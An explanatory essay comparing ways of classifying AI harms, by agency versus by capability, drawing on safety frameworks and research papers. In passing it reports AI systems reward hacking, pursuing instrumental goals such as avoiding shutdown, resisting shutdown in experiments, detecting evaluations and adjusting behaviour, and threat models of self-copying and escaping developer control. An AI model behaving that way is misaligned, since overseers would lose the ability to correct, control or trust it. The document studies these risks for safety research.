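# Does sorting AI harms by degree of agency add anything to sorting them by capability?

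## Two ways of sorting AI harms, and what it would mean for one to add to the other

Taxonomies of AI harm sort the ways AI can hurt people, so that those who build, buy or regulate AI systems know what to look for. Most sort by what a system can do, how the harm comes about, or who or what suffers it. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) drew attention instead to the degree to which a system acts as an agent, pursuing goals over many steps with little instruction and no person between its decisions and their effects. Whether sorting by agency adds anything to the older schemes, especially sorting by capability, remains in dispute.

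### The usual ways of sorting

AI developers often sort harms by dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Evaluators test a new model for each ability, and the result affects what precautions the company takes. In 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal evaluations of Astra, then an upcoming model, that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*.

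An older approach divides AI harms into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described this as a prevailing approach in the field. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, as when someone spreads a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic video, photo or recording) to disrupt an election. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps a version of this division, using the categories of malicious use and malfunctions, and adds systemic risks, which arise when many people and firms use the technology.

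AI harms can also be sorted by the damage done. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) breaks down incidents by type of harm, including harm to rights, physical safety and economic assets, using labels from the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

The same case can be classified under several of these schemes. If a criminal gang uses a model to write malware that empties a firm's bank account, the case belongs under cybersecurity, misuse and economic loss. Some schemes already include agency, though usually as an aggravating factor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses AI agents under malfunctions and says they pose heightened risks because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage. An agency-indexed category would instead group systems by how agentic they are, whatever their field of use.

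### Sorting by agency

Chan and colleagues, 22 researchers in all, declined to draw a line between agents and everything else. They named four characteristics instead, and held that a system has more agency the more of them it shows, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers give it without concrete instructions on how to do so.
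- Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which a system's makers have designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict over a long horizon.

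Chan and colleagues draw partly on principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that deals with delegation. In this theory, a principal gives a task to an agent who has different information and incentives, without specifying how to do it. Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principal and the AI system as the agent. They use the word "agent" without making any claim about consciousness, and they insist that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility away from the people who built or deployed it.

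In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used the four characteristics to decide which products belonged in a public database of agentic systems. They included 67 and excluded bare language models and products with no meaningfully higher degree of agency than ChatGPT-4o. In the next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) regrouped the characteristics as autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality, and gave some of them practical thresholds. For example, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls (requests to outside software) on its own, and it needed write access to a computer.

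Chan and colleagues illustrate an increase in agency with the task of compiling a literature review. A person using a search engine types in queries, clicks on related works, reads the papers, looks through their bibliographies, records what matters and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and then searches the literature on the internet and compiles the review without further help. WebGPT, a language model with access to a web browser, could already do this to some extent. The user no longer has to say which papers are relevant and, Chan and colleagues add, may no longer be able to.

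This change clearly shows two of the characteristics. The user specifies much less, and what the system reads next depends on what it has already read. Directness of impact rises only a little, because the system still produces a document that somebody has to read before anything else happens. Goal-directedness is harder to judge, because a search engine could also be described as pursuing an objective, namely relevant results.

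However, the two systems also differ in capability, since an ordinary search engine cannot write a literature review at all. The example shows what more agency looks like, but it does not separate more agency from more capability. That would take a case in which agency differs and capability stays the same.

### One model in two jobs

Suppose a small company uses the same language model in its accounts office in two ways. One is as a chat assistant. A clerk pastes in a supplier's invoice, the model drafts a reply, and the clerk decides whether to send it and whether to pay. The other is as an office agent. The company connects the model to the office email and the payment account and tells it to keep suppliers paid on time.

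The model's capability, meaning what it can do at its best with the necessary tools, is the same in both jobs. It reads invoices equally well and would be equally good at forging one. The only reason the chat assistant cannot pay a bill is that it has no connection to the bank. Testers who gave it the same connection would find that it pays bills equally well.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Suppose the model occasionally fills in a plausible account number when the real one is illegible, instead of asking. A test of how well it reads clean invoices would not reveal this tendency. The model has the same tendency in both jobs, but the consequences differ. In the chat window, the clerk has a chance to notice the wrong number, whereas the office agent sends money to a stranger.

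The difference lies in the affordances, meaning what a deployment lets a system reach and do, such as use tools and accounts or act without approval. Regulators have begun to treat capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), has a list for each. The propensities include a tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up. The third list covers affordances and other circumstances, such as access to tools and the level of human oversight.

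Autonomy overlaps with the last of these. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as how far an agent's designers intend it to work without its user taking part, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The company could make its clerk an approver, who must confirm every payment, or an observer, who only watches the payments go out. The model and its tools would be the same either way. Similarly, *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for how much autonomy its operators allow it. The capability rating informs the autonomy rating but does not determine it.

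Autonomy is narrower than agency. Chan and colleagues match it most closely to directness of impact, though it overlaps somewhat with their other three characteristics of agency. Their example of autonomy without agency is the factory robot. Many of these robots run for long periods with no operator, but they stay within the factory and affect only the thing they are making. Feng and colleagues describe a similar case, an agent that runs in the background all day without supervision but can use only a calculator. They call it high in autonomy and low in agency, though they define agency more loosely than the four characteristics do, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which a lack of tools restricts.

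Chan and colleagues apply their definitions of agency to whole systems, so by those definitions agency increased when the company moved its model from the chat window to the inbox. The office agent acts on the world directly, works toward a goal without a list of steps, and takes last week's payments into account when deciding whether to pay a bill today. Someone who looked only at the model's latent ability to plan would see no change. Someone else might see a change but say that "affordances" already describes it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives this last view some support. It lists long-horizon planning and the ability to operate autonomously as capabilities, "goal-pursuing" as a propensity, and the degree of model autonomy as an affordance. A developer who works through all three lists will have examined most of what makes a system agentic without using the word.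 The remaining question is whether anyone learns more by considering these features together.

### Three tests

The claim that sorting by agency "adds something" to sorting by capability can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

The prediction test is whether agency forecasts harm once capability is known. Psychologists have a term for the gain in question, incremental validity, which is the improvement in prediction from adding one measure to those already in use. With $H$ for the occurrence of harm, $C$ for capability and $A$ for agency, sorting by agency passes if

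$$P(H \mid C, A) \neq P(H \mid C)$$

or, in words, if two equally capable systems that differ in agency also differ in how likely they are to do harm. A plain correlation between agency and harm is not enough. More agentic systems may also be more capable, and capability might account for the whole of it. Nor could any amount of data decide the matter if agency always rose in lockstep with capability, so researchers first need a way of measuring one apart from the other. Chan and colleagues treat this as work still to do. They call for metrics of agency partly so that others can study when agency causes harm and when it merely correlates with it. That distinction survives even a successful forecast, since companies might simply hand their most agentic systems the riskiest jobs. An insurer could live with a correlation of that sort, but an engineer who reduced agency in the hope of preventing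 harm would be disappointed.

Sorting by agency passes the coverage test if it reveals harms that other lists leave out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe earlier argued that dividing risks into misuse and accidents leaves no good place for what they called structural risks, where a technology changes the situation in which people compete. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, although nobody misused the trains and the trains worked as intended. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that looking at agency reveals slow, diffuse harms and the gradual loss of collective control. However, a list with wide enough headings leaves nothing out. The Code of Practice, for example, lists "risks to society as a whole" as a type of risk, and almost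 any large harm fits there. A fairer standard is whether people working from the older list would have gone looking for the harm.

Under the decision test, sorting by agency adds something only if it would lead someone to act differently. Chan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might set a threshold of agency and bar systems above it from certain consequential sectors, such as energy, finance, health care, criminal justice and the military. To pass the test, such a rule has to produce some choice that existing rules would not. If a capability evaluation would have led the regulator to keep the same systems out of the same hospitals, the agency threshold changes only how the decision is documented.

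A framing can pass one of these tests and fail another, as the structural perspective does in the case of an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. The perspective adds no coverage, because any list with a heading for accidents already includes that death, but it does change the remedy. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better vision software would not have helped, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to regulation and legal liability instead.

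Sorting by agency could likewise add something in one sense but not in another. It might predict mistaken payments very well in a country without changing any accounts office's practice, because the law there already requires a person to approve every payment. A slow drift of decisions from people to machines might belong on the list of harms years before anyone has the incident records to predict it. And a regulator might reasonably adopt a rule based on agency because inspectors can check in an afternoon whether a system has write access, even if the rule predicts harm no better than a capability score does.

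### Four positions

Chan and colleagues, and later Casper and colleagues, hold that agency is a source of harm in its own right, with risks that stem specifically from the four characteristics. Others regard agency as another capability, or a set of capabilities, that evaluators can test for, as they do for hacking skill. For example, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, propose studying "agenticness" as a set of measurable capabilities. Agency can also be seen as a setting that developers and customers choose at deployment, a view that draws on Feng and colleagues' argument about autonomy. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, hold that agency is a status people attribute to humans or machines in particular social contexts, and deny that it is a quantity a system can have more or less of.

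## The case that agency is a source of harm in its own right

Chan and colleagues regard agency as a source of harm distinct from mistakes and bugs. They quote a definition of algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". Under that definition, whoever wrote the instructions controls what the program does, so any harm must come from a mistake in the instructions or from somebody's bad intentions. Chan and colleagues accept the definition for many purposes, but argue that it fails for systems that learn, because these respond to their surroundings in ways that nobody wrote down.

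### From delegation to harm

People delegate a task to save effort, and they would save none if they had to spell out every step. So they state the goal and leave the means open. A system that chooses its own means can search among more solutions than a person would think to list, and some of them may be better. When the AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in one game looked like an error but turned out to be pivotal. Chan and colleagues take the move as evidence that more agentic systems could find solutions that people would not.

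The same freedom limits developers' control. They choose an objective, usually a number to maximise, and a training procedure, and a learning system's behaviour results from both rather than from rules written line by line. The number is a stand-in for what they want, and a good one is hard to write. Even a system trained on a well-chosen objective may behave quite differently in a new setting.

Harm can then follow even when everyone means well and the training works. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by rewarding it for its score. The system learned to earn a high score by leaving the course and driving the boat in circles, without finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Chan and colleagues warn that it could have extremely bad results in finance, health care or law.

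Chan and colleagues call a factory robot autonomous but not agentic because it affects only the product it is making. This example helps to show that the argument depends more on whether a system's effects can be predicted than on whether a person is operating it. An engineer knows beforehand what a welding arm will do, and it is just as predictable without an operator.

But saying that the robot has no agency fits badly with a definition that treats agency as a matter of degree. The robot welds the car door without a human intervening, so it should score fairly high on directness of impact. It would be more consistent to say that it scores fairly high on that characteristic and very low on underspecification and long-term planning. On this reading, the absence of a human is dangerous mainly when the system also has choices to make.

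### Three groups of harm

Chan and colleagues expect three groups of harm from more agentic systems. They seldom name the characteristic responsible, but their examples usually suggest one.

Systemic harms are embedded throughout a society, and delayed harms appear long after their cause. Both can come from decisions that seem trivial one at a time. Chan and colleagues mention evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They give more detail on social media recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. If the reward depends on engagement over a long period, the system can increase it by showing people what they like or by changing what they like. Long-term planning and goal-directedness together produce the incentive to change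 people's tastes, which would be much weaker if the recommender were built only to get the next click.

The recommender is a better example than the rent algorithm, because a crude pricing formula that does no planning could also push up rents if enough landlords used it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the harms people attribute to social media do not involve algorithms trained to act over long periods, and that the evidence for many of those harms is mixed. Agency explains the incentive to manipulate users better than it explains systemic harm in general.

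The second group is collective disempowerment, in which a community loses the ability to decide together how to govern itself. This could happen openly, if a government let a system set its tax policy. It could also happen gradually, as organisations each hand over important functions and judge their own contribution to the problem too small to worry about. Power could also become concentrated in what Chan and colleagues, borrowing a term from sociology, call the "coding elite": software developers, technology executives, investors and engineering professors. Large companies already produce most large-scale results in machine learning, and more agentic systems would let them put their products in charge of more of society.

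This group of harms comes from underspecification and directness of impact, because an organisation can hand over a whole function only if the system needs neither detailed instructions nor approval for each action. Long-term planning then makes the system hard to supervise, since an explanation of one decision may reveal little about the plan it belongs to. Chan and colleagues draw here on the view that political authority is legitimate only if people can know why it acts as it does.

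The third group consists of harms that nobody has yet identified. Such a category is impossible to check, so the case for it rests on two behaviours that Chan and colleagues offer as likely sources: reward hacking, which they link explicitly to goal-directedness, and the pursuit of instrumental goals, which are useful as steps toward something else. Having money and avoiding shutdown help with almost any project, so a system might pursue either without being asked to. This involves goal-directedness and long-term planning, since acquired resources usually become useful only later. The evidence in 2023 was slight. Experimenters had found that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express a desire for wealth, or to try to talk its operator out of shutting it down. Chan and colleagues warned against overstating this, because expressing a goal is different from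 pursuing it.

### Risk and the control a user gives up

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control a user cedes to a system, the more risks to people arise. They distinguish five levels of agent by what the model decides and what is left to people.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
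| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which preset path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function, including the tool and its inputs | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including what new code to write and run | Only the original request |

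The chat assistant in the accounts office, which drafts replies for a clerk, is a simple processor. The office agent that pays suppliers is a multi-step agent as long as it can use only the email and payment functions it came with. If it could write and run its own program to move money another way, it would be fully autonomous, which is the level that Mitchell and colleagues say nobody should build.

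To find out how risk changes from level to level, they collected statements about agents from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. From these they drew up a list of 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy, and judged what happens to each as autonomy increases. They describe three patterns, and a value can show more than one:

- Inherent risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level. Seven values have them: accuracy, consistency, equity, humanlikeness, sustainability, trust and truthfulness.
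- Amplified risks are existing vulnerabilities that autonomy magnifies. Nine values have them: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness.
- Countervailing relationships are those in which more autonomy brings both risks and opportunities. Five values have them: assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability.

The counts add up to 21 because all seven values with inherent risks also show a second pattern. Mitchell and colleagues classify each of the 14 values as either amplified or countervailing, so in their judgement autonomy affects all of them.

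Some of these judgements come with a clear mechanism. An agent with access to its owner's bank account to make purchases could also empty the account. Security changes sharply at the top level of agency, where an agent writes its own code and can create openings that developers did not foresee. At lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use and can block it from contacting third parties.

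However, the analysis is a structured reading of what people have written about agents. Mitchell and colleagues did not count incidents at each level or run the same model at two levels and compare the damage, so their totals should not be mistaken for measurements. Some of their material is advertising, which is better evidence of what companies hope to sell than of what goes wrong. The labels are also somewhat inconsistent. The main text lists humanlikeness as an amplified risk and equity as a countervailing one, while the appendix swaps them, which leaves the totals unchanged.

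### Removing agency and keeping capability

If agency is a source of harm, removing most of it from a very capable system should make that system much safer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own.

Bengio and colleagues describe affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence as the three pillars of agency. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An ordinary image classifier has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its designers weighted mistakes about one class of image twice as heavily as mistakes about another. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars to be dangerous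 in the ways they fear, and that removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss of control. They would keep intelligence, eliminate goal-directedness and allow very few affordances.

The proposed system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain a set of observations, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. When several theories fit the evidence, the machine averages over them, giving more weight to those that are simpler and fit better. If two equally good theories disagree about whether an action is harmful, the system should report the uncertainty, whereas an ordinary neural network might use only one theory and give an overconfident answer.

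A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), traces the danger in current systems to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and are then rewarded for answers that evaluators like. The paper proposes changing both steps to keep such goals out. Its training method marks most text as somebody's claim, so that the system has to explain why a person would write it rather than just imitate it. The method also never rewards a prediction for what happens after people receive it. A forecaster trained this way would not be rewarded for flattering its users or nudging an election toward the result it had predicted.

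If the whole system has to act, separate code that people can inspect would propose the action, and the predictor would estimate the chance that it causes harm and block it if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a proposal to deploy a software patch. It treats the predictor as one safeguard that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

The 2026 paper includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to be wrong in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training pushes it to do that. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor. The paper also has no finished method for marking up the training text, only a list of requirements that such a method would have to meet. LawZero's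 *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, adds that the argument does not by itself show that larger agentic systems built on the predictor, which LawZero is now working toward, would be safe.

Scientist AI could eventually provide a comparison between two systems of similar capability and very different agency, which the literature-review example lacked. For now it is a design supported by a theoretical argument. A user could also easily add agency back. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that a user could build an agent around the unchanged predictor by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results.

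This supports the idea that agency is necessary for some dangers, though hardly sufficient. According to the same paper, both the likelihood and the severity of misalignment increase with capability. The paper also counts intelligence as part of agency, although intelligence is not one of the four characteristics, so its claim that agency is dangerous is partly a claim about capability.

### Source or amplifier

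Agency might cause harm by itself, or it might only make existing faults worse. Let $F$ stand for the presence of a fault, such as a false belief or a security hole, with $H$ for harm and $A$ for agency as before. If agency is only an amplifier, it should make no difference where there is no fault to amplify:

$$P(H \mid A_{\text{high}}, \text{no } F) = P(H \mid A_{\text{low}}, \text{no } F)$$

If agency is a source of harm in its own right, the left side should be larger.

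Mitchell and colleagues mostly describe agency amplifying existing harms, which is how they define their largest group. For five of the nine values in that group, including accuracy and truthfulness, the harm starts with a flaw in the underlying model. In their main historical example, the fault was also in the computers. In 1980, computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. Giving the computers the authority to respond would have made the fault far more dangerous, but would not have created it.

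Safety is a better candidate for an area where agency itself causes harm. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that actions which each seem safe could combine into something harmful. For example, an office agent might correctly pay each of forty invoices on the day it arrives and leave the company unable to pay its staff on Friday. But a critic could say the agent was faulty all along because it didn't keep track of the company's cash.

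The boat in CoastRunners raises the same difficulty. The system amplified a fault only if a badly chosen reward counts as one, since nothing failed to work as designed. Chan and colleagues have good reason to limit faults to failures to work as designed, because any goal short enough to write down will leave out things people care about, and calling every omission a fault would make the amplifier view true by definition. But the harm comes from an incomplete goal together with a system that pursues it literally. A person who wants to win the race can play with the same scoring system and still head for the finish line.

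Reward hacking also depends on capability. Chan and colleagues report that larger models, or models with more training, can suddenly hack their rewards much more because they are better at finding unexpected ways to earn them. If the kind of goal stays the same while the hacking increases, agency cannot be the whole explanation.

Instrumental goals are a purer case, at least in theory. A system might resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing a reasonable task. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues cite more recent experiments in which systems did resist shutdown when their objectives were incomplete. This behavior is stronger evidence than a model's stated wishes, but the incomplete objectives again raise the question of what counts as a fault.

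Collective disempowerment is the case that best survives the test. Suppose a system set taxes wisely, made no errors and had no hidden aims. Citizens would still have lost their say over taxation, and a better system would not restore it. The harm lies in the delegation. Chan and colleagues insist that such a loss would result from human decisions and would not be inevitable, which fits their wider refusal to shift responsibility from people to machines. This means that agency makes the harm possible but does not force anyone to choose it.

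Even if agency only amplifies other faults, it can still be a cause of harm in the everyday sense. If the office agent sends money to an account number it made up, the company could have prevented the loss either by fixing the model or by having a clerk approve payments. The evidence gives less support to the stronger claim that agency would do comparable harm even if nothing else were wrong.

### Could some agents lower the risk?

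In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that one kind of agent makes disaster less likely. A language agent is a language model inside a program that stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The program records what the agent observes, gives the model the relevant sentences and prompts it for a plan. In a simulated town called Smallville, an agent named Sam Moore started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading the neighbours to vote for him.

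Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents avoid several problems of reinforcement learning. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, and rewarded it according to the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. People could instruct a language agent in English, and its model would distinguish stacking the brick from flipping it. Another system learned to open chests with keys in a place where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them for their own sake. A language agent could avoid this mistake if somebody told it what the keys were for. People could also read a language agent's plans and stop it if they saw something alarming.

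They illustrate the effect with an earlier estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which concerns the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) if someone develops it. Carlsmith gave a probability of 0.4 that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that perform similarly, 0.65 that some systems will then seek power, 0.4 that they will permanently disempower humanity, and 0.95 that this will amount to an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these come to about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third figures by ten and halve the second, which gives

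$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005$$

or 0.05%. With milder reductions, the result is 1.9%. They offer the numbers to make the argument concrete, and no experiment stands behind the size of the reductions.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that more agency is safer, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mainly compare language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning, and both kinds act on their own. The estimate does count against any simple rule that harm rises with agency, since the form in which a system holds its goals may matter as much as how agentic it is.

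The two designs are also less distinct than they look. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that developers typically use reinforcement learning to make language models follow instructions and please their users, which makes the models more goal-directed. A badly chosen reward could therefore still affect a language agent through the model inside it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether a future model might secretly develop its own goals. They reply that such a model would not know its answers were steering an agent, and would have to store any long-term plan in a memory that people can read. Their reply is less reassuring now that some systems can detect when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues report.

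Other replies concern what written plans leave out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted a version of their argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, where a commenter asked how much of an agent's real beliefs and desires text can capture, and whether the underlying model would be secure against attack. Models sometimes give reasons that omit what influenced them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment in which hints in the question swayed two older models, which then justified their answers without mentioning the hints, an effect they could not reproduce with GPT-4. They concede that a language agent could behave dangerously in an unfamiliar situation. Their example is a deep-sea mining vessel, out of contact with its owners, that discovers intelligent life and keeps mining. They doubt that a human would be more reliable.

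Another objection is that an agent which follows instructions faithfully will also follow bad ones. According to Kirk-Giannini, Yum argues that aligning AI systems is therefore likely to make people less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns, but answers that the original claim was only about humans losing control of an AI system. An agent could lower that risk and still be more useful to a criminal.

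Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also accept that it may be safer not to build agents at all, and they do not recommend making AI systems more agentic. But they worry that systems built only to answer questions might unexpectedly develop goals as they improve. Bengio's group has a similar worry about implicit agency and wants to train a system that never acquires goals, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer goals that people write down and can check.

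## The case that agency is one more capability

Some people regard agency as one more capability. They argue that a system can be good or bad at planning a long project, picking the right tool and working for hours without help, and that testers can test each of these abilities. On this view, a separate scale for agency is a mistake because it counts the same abilities twice.

Suppose an evaluator scores the accounts-office model on reading invoices, operating payment software and planning a month of payments around the cash available. A colleague then gives the model a high score for agency because it can run the company's payments for a month unaided. The colleague has only combined the three earlier scores, and anyone who adds the agency score to them will make the model look more dangerous than it is. In the notation of the prediction test, if anyone who knows capability $C$ can calculate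 agency $A$ from it, then

$$P(H \mid C, A) = P(H \mid C)$$

This would hold for every kind of harm, and proving it would not require incident records. The argument is sound if agency consists only of abilities, so most of the dispute is about whether it does.

### Planning on a list of dangers

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. It defines extreme risks as those with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The list includes long-horizon planning alongside cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. A model has the planning capability if it can make plans with many interdependent steps, adapt them to obstacles or adversaries, and do so in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error.

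This is close to what Chan and colleagues call long-term planning, but they ask what a system's makers designed or trained it to do, while Shevlane and colleagues ask what it can do. Another item on the list, self-proliferation, sounds even more like agency. It covers a model's ability to break out of the computers it runs on, earn money and use the money to run other AI systems. Shevlane and colleagues also treat this as a skill that testers can look for in advance.

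"Model evaluation for extreme risks" offers a rule of thumb that makes a separate measure of agency look unnecessary. Under this rule, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. An evaluator who assumes the worst about a model's aims does not need to know how strongly it pursues them.

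Shevlane and colleagues accept the capability view only in part. They write that agency is "partly" a question of capabilities, meaning whether a model can pursue goals effectively. They assign the rest to alignment evaluations, which test what a model is inclined to do. For example, testers should check whether a chatbot has learned the goal of manipulating its users, and whether a model resists when a user tries to build it into an autonomous system with harmful goals.

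### How OpenAI's framework treated autonomy

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published a first version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked "model autonomy" as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI included autonomy because it would let people misuse models at large scale in ways that adapt to attempts to stop them, and because a model would need it to acquire resources, improve itself or copy itself out of the company's control. Each category, including autonomy, had four levels of risk.

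| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly tells it to |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, or carry out well-specified coding tasks on a small practice project |
| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine learning tasks in a working codebase that would be a significant step toward improving itself |
| Critical | Survive and copy itself with minimal instruction, get its own files past current security, or do AI research fully autonomously |

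OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower. This is a scale of capability, but it follows two of the four characteristics of agency quite closely, because the instructions become vaguer and the chains of action longer with each level.

The scale also combined skills that need not go together. A model might be excellent at AI research and very bad at paying for its own servers, but either ability alone would have put it at the critical level. In April 2025, OpenAI split model autonomy into three categories. AI self-improvement remained a Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions such as a cyberattack without human direction, became a Research Category. So did autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes a model's ability to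 survive, copy itself and resist shutdown.

Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
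- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI did not specify which criteria long-range autonomy failed, saying only that the threat models (accounts of how the ability would lead to severe harm) were not yet mature enough. The demotion therefore implies that OpenAI could not yet trace a clear enough path from autonomy alone to a catastrophe. It does not imply that OpenAI thought autonomy was harmless or no longer considered it a capability. OpenAI committed to developing better tests and listed promotion to a Tracked Category as a possible next step for autonomous replication.

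Autonomy also remained part of the categories that OpenAI still tracked. One way for a model to reach the critical level in biology is to complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention, once connected to the right equipment. In cybersecurity, one way is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. Someone who holds the capability view can argue from these thresholds that a separate agency score would count autonomy twice. But the thresholds also fit the opposing view, since if autonomy makes a model more worrying in both biology and cybersecurity, it applies across fields of use, as a category based on agency does.

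This was OpenAI's policy until it began making further changes in August 2026. Anthropic uses the word "autonomy" differently. The first "autonomy threat model" in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is misalignment in high-stakes settings, so autonomy refers to a way a catastrophe could happen rather than a skill a model has. Anthropic argues that the risk is low because its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, known misalignment would do little harm, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of what remains. Only the first of these claims makes the danger depend on what models can do.

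This emphasis is fairly recent. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, noted that the company had so far applied its Responsible Scaling Policy mainly to misuse by people. Other developers have since accepted outside scrutiny of misalignment risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by a research group that evaluates AI models, covers these risks in agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

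### Measuring independent work in hours

If the ability to work alone is a capability, evaluators need a unit for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability.

To estimate it, METR collected over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and took an average of the times of those who succeeded. METR then connects a model to a set of tools and runs it six times on each task. Finally, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

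$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is a measure of how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half. Anyone who wants a more reliable worker can read off the 80% horizon instead, which is $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, for example, a model with a horizon of eight hours at 50% would have a horizon of two hours at 80%.

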